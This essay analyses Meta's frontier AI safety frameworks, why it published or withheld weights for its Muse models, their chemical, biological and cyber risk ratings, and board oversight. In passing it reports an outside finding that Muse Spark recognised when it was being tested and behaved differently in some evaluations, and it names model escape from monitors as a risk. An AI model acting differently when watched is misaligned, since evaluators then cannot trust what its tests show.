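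Meta's choice of dangers is fairly conventional. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, found a growing consensus that safety documents should include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps someone plan such an attack, but there's no comparable test of whether a company has become too powerful.

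Still, the omission is odd for a company whose chief executive worries most about centralization. In his August essay, Zuckerberg called a laboratory keeping a powerful model for itself the most dangerous scenario. Meta's 2025 rules prescribed something close to that. If a model reached the high risk level, only a core research team could use it until Meta had reduced the risk. "Deploy with mitigations" fits his essay better than that restriction does.

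Under a framework designed to address his fear, Meta could at least track how far its best internal model was ahead of any model outsiders could use or download. Meta does promise reports on internal use in its April rules, but it would send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate", and the reports concern catastrophic risks such as a model escaping its monitors.

### The ratings and the releases

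The table gives Meta's ratings for chemical and biological risk, the only area where Meta has reported a possible high rating for any of these models.

| Model | Chemical and biological risk | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Probably high before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Withheld |
| Muse Glimmer | No known rating | Published |
| Muse Wonder Full | High not ruled out before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Withheld |
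| Muse Spark Open | No known rating, but Meta added safety training | Published |
| Muse Ember | Below the high level | Withheld |

The safety explanation fits Muse Spark well. Meta's testers couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon if it had no safeguards, so Meta trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. On a test of requests related to biological weapons, Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta's example of an acceptable result was 80%.

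But Meta measured those refusals on the deployed system, which includes protections that a downloaded copy would lack. Under the April framework, when Meta is considering publishing a model, its testers must assume that an attacker can retrain it, and they train it further on dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. A model can therefore be acceptable behind an API and too dangerous to download. A company with no interest in revenue could have applied these rules and kept Muse Spark closed.

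According to BestHub's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a secondhand summary of an interview, Wang said Muse Spark stayed closed because it triggered safety checks in biochemistry, cyber capabilities and loss of control. Meta's own report rated the cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower even before safeguards, though Wang may have meant the preliminary tests that prompt a closer look. If the summary is accurate, Meta has named a danger, but biological and chemical weapons were already in the February 2025 framework, so they can hardly be the "novel" concerns in the letter that followed.

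The Muse Spark report also contains evidence that publishing the model would have added less danger than its rating suggests. Meta gave Muse Spark and three unnamed open models tests based on the hardest steps in making and using weapons.

| Score on the hardest steps, % | Muse Spark | Best of the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

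An attacker could already download a model that did better than Muse Spark on the biological tests and equally well on the operational ones. Muse Spark was ahead only in chemistry. These results make it harder to argue that Meta withheld a uniquely dangerous capability. But a dangerous model isn't safe just because another one exists, and these are only a few of many tests.

Then Meta published Muse Spark Open, a later relative of the model that probably reached the high level. Meta's rules call for an updated safety report when a model goes from closed deployment to open release. The Free Press Journal cites a PyTorch blog post saying that the open version received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without external guardrails. The Free Press Journal's account of the release gives no risk rating.

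If that training taught the model to refuse more often, fine-tuning can probably undo it. If it removed the dangerous knowledge, an attacker would have to teach the model that knowledge again, which is harder. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the results of its own attempts to retrain Muse Spark Open for harmful purposes.

The release could also fit the rules if the marginal risk had fallen. To measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task, Meta compares people using it with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Those existing models had improved since Muse Spark's launch, with the arrival of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. So Meta could have judged a Spark model too risky to publish in April and acceptable six months later without changing its standards. Outsiders can test this explanation, because it implies that Meta should also publish Muse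 Wonder once downloadable models from other companies are about as capable in the dangerous areas.

Muse Glimmer is less informative, because Meta may not have owed anyone a rating for it. The April framework counts a model as frontier if it is likely to be especially capable in a dangerous area or if training it took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. For Glimmer's 30 billion weights, the limit would correspond to

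$$D = \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 30 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{14}$$

or about 560 trillion tokens, an implausible amount of text for a model that size. Glimmer is also much weaker than Muse Spark.

Meta has released a model card for Muse Wonder, which summarizes the model's tests and limitations, and said a full safety report would follow. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that, as with Muse Spark, Meta couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* says the safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a model. Meta can't make someone who has the model's weights run these classifiers.

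The cyber results give another reason for caution. In one test of hacking ability, Muse Wonder Full captured 92 targets, only 21 of them through the weakness the designers had in mind and the other 71 through different ones. A model that finds weaknesses the designers didn't plan for is harder to assess with a fixed set of tests.

Meta can name a danger that plausibly applies to Muse Wonder's weights, but it hasn't publicly shown that the danger is greater than with Muse Spark Open, whose best-documented relative had nearly the same rating. The danger could still be greater, because Muse Wonder is more capable overall and a "high" rating covers a wide range.

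### What a mismatch proves

If Meta keeps a model with a high risk rating closed, that is weak evidence of a safety motive, because a company protecting its sales would do the same. Meta's motive is easier to judge when it publishes a model despite a high rating or withholds one despite a low rating.

Muse Ember, which Meta rates below the high level, looks like the latter. Under the April framework, such a model would count as safe to deploy broadly without specific safeguards against catastrophe, and deployment includes publishing weights. But the framework also allows Meta to consider other factors in its final decisions. Although it can stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model, it does not require Meta to publish a safe one.

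If Ember's weights would also be safe to release, then Meta didn't withhold them because of danger as it defines it. It may still have had a reason other than revenue, such as avoiding the work of supporting another open model. Ember wouldn't tell us why Meta closed Muse Wonder, but it would show that Meta withholds some models for reasons its safety rules don't cover, so we shouldn't assume that safety explains why it withholds the others.

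Meta has three possible replies.

Nobody can recall published weights, so Meta should require better evidence of safety before publishing a model than before selling access to it. Suppose a model would stay useful for two years, but testers learn a month after launch that it helps people make weapons. Meta could shut off a closed model at once, while downloaded copies of an open one would remain dangerous for another 23 months. The tests also aren't entirely reliable. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Muse Spark, found that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had seen. Meta found signs that this changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of the three involved dangerous capabilities.

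This is a good argument for leaving a margin of safety. But it applies at least as strongly to Muse Spark Open, because a model related to it probably reached the high level and Ember reportedly didn't.

Meta could also argue that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. That matters a great deal for Muse Spark and Muse Wonder, whose moderate ratings depend on safeguards, but it matters for Ember only if its low rating also depends on them. It probably doesn't, because the April rules set a model's level before safeguards are applied. But Meta adjusts its tests to the planned release, and a model intended only for the API doesn't have to go through the extra training that Meta uses to test open weights. Meta took the same approach in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, testing the model again because outside developers could build their own agent software around it through the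 API. Ember's rating therefore may not reflect how dangerous its weights would be, although Meta could find out by running the tests it needs for any open release.

Finally, a small model may reveal something about the larger model used to train it, which for Ember was Muse Wonder Full. Someone with Ember's weights could query it without limit and see the exact probability it gives every possible next token, which would help them copy what Ember learned from the larger model. API customers can copy some of this too, but Meta can limit and monitor their use.

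If Muse Wonder's dangerous knowledge had passed into Ember, Meta's tests of Ember should have detected it. Otherwise, the weights mostly reveal commercially valuable information, and keeping it secret protects Meta's lead. Zuckerberg has also argued for "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", and complained that some people frame distillation as harmful. He can defend other people's freedom to distil models without giving them the weights that make it easiest, but he can't easily call distillation dangerous when the model is Meta's.

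The replies leave Meta with a reasonable safety case for closing Muse Spark and Muse Wonder, and a weak one for Ember.

### A board that can refuse

In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. This would be a substantial change from the April framework, under which Wang, the Chief AI Officer, approves deployments and the board has general oversight of product and regulatory compliance. Employees can report violations confidentially, but those reports ultimately go to the internal governance team, Wang and his director of alignment and risk.

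Zuckerberg acknowledged in the same passage that Meta is "founder-controlled". With a majority of the votes, he can elect directors and replace those who refuse him, so the board's power over releases lasts only as long as he respects it. He also pointed out that the heads of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases, and he encouraged them to adopt similar structures. The board still offers some protection, because directors have legal duties and a public refusal or resignation would embarrass him. But a board he can replace offers little protection when he badly wants to release something, which is the case that matters most.

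The promise also covers only one of the two dangers in Zuckerberg's essay. The board can stop Meta from releasing an unsafe model, but it gains no power to make Meta publish a safe one or to object when Meta uses a powerful model internally and keeps it from everyone else. Zuckerberg calls that last scenario the most dangerous.

Meta launched Muse Wonder two months after the promise, under a newly named framework that could contain the criteria the board was meant to approve. But there is no public record of a board vote, an approved set of criteria or a review of a particular release, and Help Net Security's launch coverage attributes the risk assessment simply to Meta. Boards often work in private, so the directors may have done all of this. Still, Zuckerberg offered the arrangement as a reason to trust Meta, and outsiders can't rely on it much until they can see that it exists. Meta could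 publish the criteria and say, for each release, whether the board found that the model met them.

So the board gives the other-means reading little support for now, because it is still a promise with a weak enforcement mechanism.

### Wang's warning

In late November 2026, Wang published an essay on X arguing that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. The Free Press Journal reports that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, and expects models to automate AI research. He criticised industry colleagues for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to build it safely. He thinks keeping people in charge will probably require the whole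 industry to leave its "default path".

Wang sounds much more worried than Zuckerberg did in August. Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories must devote substantial computing power to self-improving AI to stay competitive, and that an AI directing its own goals "is not inherently harmful" if the balance of power favours people. Giving everyone an agent is a weaker answer to Wang's doubts about control.

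Meta's April framework treats the ability to do a senior research engineer's work on improving AI as a sign of possible high risk, because models could then advance faster than Meta can test them. If Wang's forecast is right, Meta's models should soon reach the high level for loss of control. That would give Meta a newer safety reason to keep weights private, and a reason to limit its own use of the models.

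Wang didn't say whether Meta was on the default path. According to Expansión, he also didn't propose specific changes. A few hours earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories agree on common limits that depend on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models.

When critics pointed out that Wang was helping to run the race he described, he replied on 23 November that he and Zuckerberg had delayed Muse's launch by several months for safety reasons. He also cited Zuckerberg's call to devote most computing power to users' needs.

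A delay of several months would be better evidence of sincere concern than keeping a model closed, because a delay loses Meta time and money, while closing a model can earn it money. Zuckerberg had said something similar in October about slowing internal work. But both men were defending their own conduct, and Clubic reports that Meta launched the Muse agent on 8 September despite flaws it had found in testing. Meta may have delayed the launch to fix the worst problems and accepted the others. Even if Wang's account is entirely right, it explains why a product came out late, not why people who can now use Muse Wonder through Meta's API can't download it.
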